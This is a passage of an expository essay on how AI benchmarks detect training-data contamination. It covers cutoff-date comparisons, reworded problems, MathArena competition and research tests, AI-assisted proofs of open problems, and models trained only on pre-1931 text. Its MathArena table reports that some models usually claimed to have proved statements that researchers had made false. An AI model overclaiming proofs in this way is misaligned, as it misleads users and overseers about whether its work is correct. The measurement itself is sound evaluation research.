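Later contests may also be harder. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, correct for this by using models with later cutoffs, whose training data could have included all the problems. Suppose a model scores 60% on problems from before its cutoff and 45% on later ones, while the comparison models go from 70% to 64%. Harder problems then explain 6 of the 15 points, leaving 9 as the estimated effect of contamination. On LiveCodeBench, they found:

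| Model | Training cutoff | Drop beyond the comparison models' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | July 2024 | 5.1 points |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 points |
| Kimi K2 | December 2024 | −0.2 points |

Only the first two are convincing signs of contamination. DeepSeek's largest drops came at dates before its cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie do not count it. They treat GPT-5's large negative figure as a sign that the comparison models were a poor match for it, so the correction can also fail in the other direction.

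Dates are even harder to interpret when the questions are about world events. Zhang and Stadie tested five recent models on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test. They used only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Yet four of the five models did significantly better on the older half of their questions, a pattern usually taken as evidence of leakage. When they restricted all five models to the same short period, the differences nearly vanished. A model's training data contain more about the circumstances of an event that happens soon after its cutoff than of one a year later.

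They also prove that the scores alone cannot separate this advantage from leakage, no matter how many questions one collects. A steady score before and after the cutoff doesn't prove that the test is free of leakage either. Using suitable comparisons, they found one likely case of leakage, a jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, though only 60 of the questions predate it.

Even a vague memory of leaked information can distort a forecasting score. Suppose a model without leaked information would give an event a probability of 0.4, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.36. If a partly memorized article raises the forecast to 0.7, the error falls to 0.09. That drop is three-quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome for certain.

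Rewording dated problems can hide evidence that a model remembers them. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing which programs would solve them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on original problems published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but the reworded problems showed no clear decline. Memory of a problem apparently helped less once its wording had changed. A benchmark that a language model has written from older material may therefore show no decline at the cutoff even if the model being tested was trained on that material.

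### New competitions

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on mathematics competitions within hours or days after they take place. Balunovic and colleagues used the scores of human contestants to compare the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME. If the same share of contestants scored above 60% in one year and above 50% in the other, they treated those two scores as equal.

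By this measure, many models scored 10 to 20 points too high on the 2024 problems, which had been online longer, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points too high. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous competition. The comparison assumes problems that are harder for people are also harder for models.

Leech noted that some of the 2025 AIME problems already had close variants online. The MathArena researchers found 8 such problems among the 30, but only one in HMMT. Most were easy and made little difference to the results.

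Scores on fresh problems have since risen quickly. The best model available before the 2025 US mathematical olympiad, which requires full proofs, scored just under 5% on it. On the 2026 olympiad, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%, according to MathArena's May 2026 report, *Beyond Benchmarks*. Zhang and Stadie give August 2025 as GPT-5.4's cutoff, and the contest took place in March 2026, so memorization is unlikely to explain that model's score. Practice on thousands of older olympiad problems probably helped, as it does for human contestants.

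MathArena also writes questions from the abstracts of new research papers. The table gives results on papers from early 2026.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the answer to a research question | 74% | 67% | 66% |
| Decline to prove a false statement | 72% | 38% | 16% |
| Write a proof that a computer can check | 17% | 17% | 15% |

The middle row shows results on statements that the researchers had altered to make them false. A model passed if it identified the error or reported that it had no proof. GPT-5.4 and Gemini answered about two-thirds of the research questions correctly, but usually claimed to have proved the false statements. So a model can generalise well to new mathematics and still be unreliable when a question has a false premise.

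The last row is already out of date. The proofs in that row had to be in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and by the end of the year models had helped write far longer ones.

### Problems nobody had solved

An open problem is a stricter held-out test than a new contest problem, because nobody knew the answer when developers collected the training data. Models helped solve several famous open problems in late 2026.

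The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that came out of work with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, so the answer is no.

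OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

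Verbatim recall cannot explain these results. Semantic duplicates in the usual sense cannot either, because a text that taught how to solve one of these problems would have contained most of a solution. The models needed lemmas and techniques from the existing literature, but mathematicians also use old results to prove new ones.

The successes differ in how far they went beyond that literature. AI-assisted searches in 2026 also raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). Kambhampati's account of language models as approximate retrieval fits this case fairly well, because the searches extended a known method, but it fits a new construction much less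 well.

These proofs are poor evidence of average reliability, because we hear about the successes and rarely learn how many attempts failed. Suppose a company tries 1,000 open problems with a system that has a 0.5% chance of solving each. It can expect five proofs, any of which might be famous, even though the system fails 99.5% of the time. A proof checker makes such a system useful by rejecting the failures, but most tasks have no equivalent check. People also contributed. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although by Alpöge's own account Claude was well ahead near the end.

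### Models that have read only old books

Famous open problems are of limited use as tests because there are few of them and nobody knows in advance how hard they are. If developers train a model only on text from before a certain year, every later discovery becomes a test question with a known answer. Telling a modern model to ignore later discoveries is a poor substitute because the instruction does not reliably remove that knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

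Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, they report that surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This pattern shows that the model's knowledge runs out, but it doesn't measure how well the model could forecast. A description of a moon landing, for example, may be surprising because of the event or the vocabulary.

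Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens and wrote a benchmark of 2,344 historical events. It tests whether the model knows what happened before its cutoff and is ignorant of what came after, since a model that knew nothing would pass a test of ignorance alone. Another family of models, Ranke-4B, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to Kocur, so researchers can compare models with cutoffs before and after an event.

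Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. A reprint may have a modern preface, and the software that turns scanned pages into text can introduce errors. Talkie's developers avoided recognition software based on modern AI models because it can insert present-day facts into an old document.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

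A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model limited to old books might fail simply for lack of data. Some developers now train models on 15 trillion tokens, about 280 times as much text as Luo and colleagues had. Success would be more informative, but by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and the geometry he needed was decades old. The result would therefore depend on how much help the model got in combining these ideas. Anyone running the test today knows the answer and could give it away through the choice and order of their questions.
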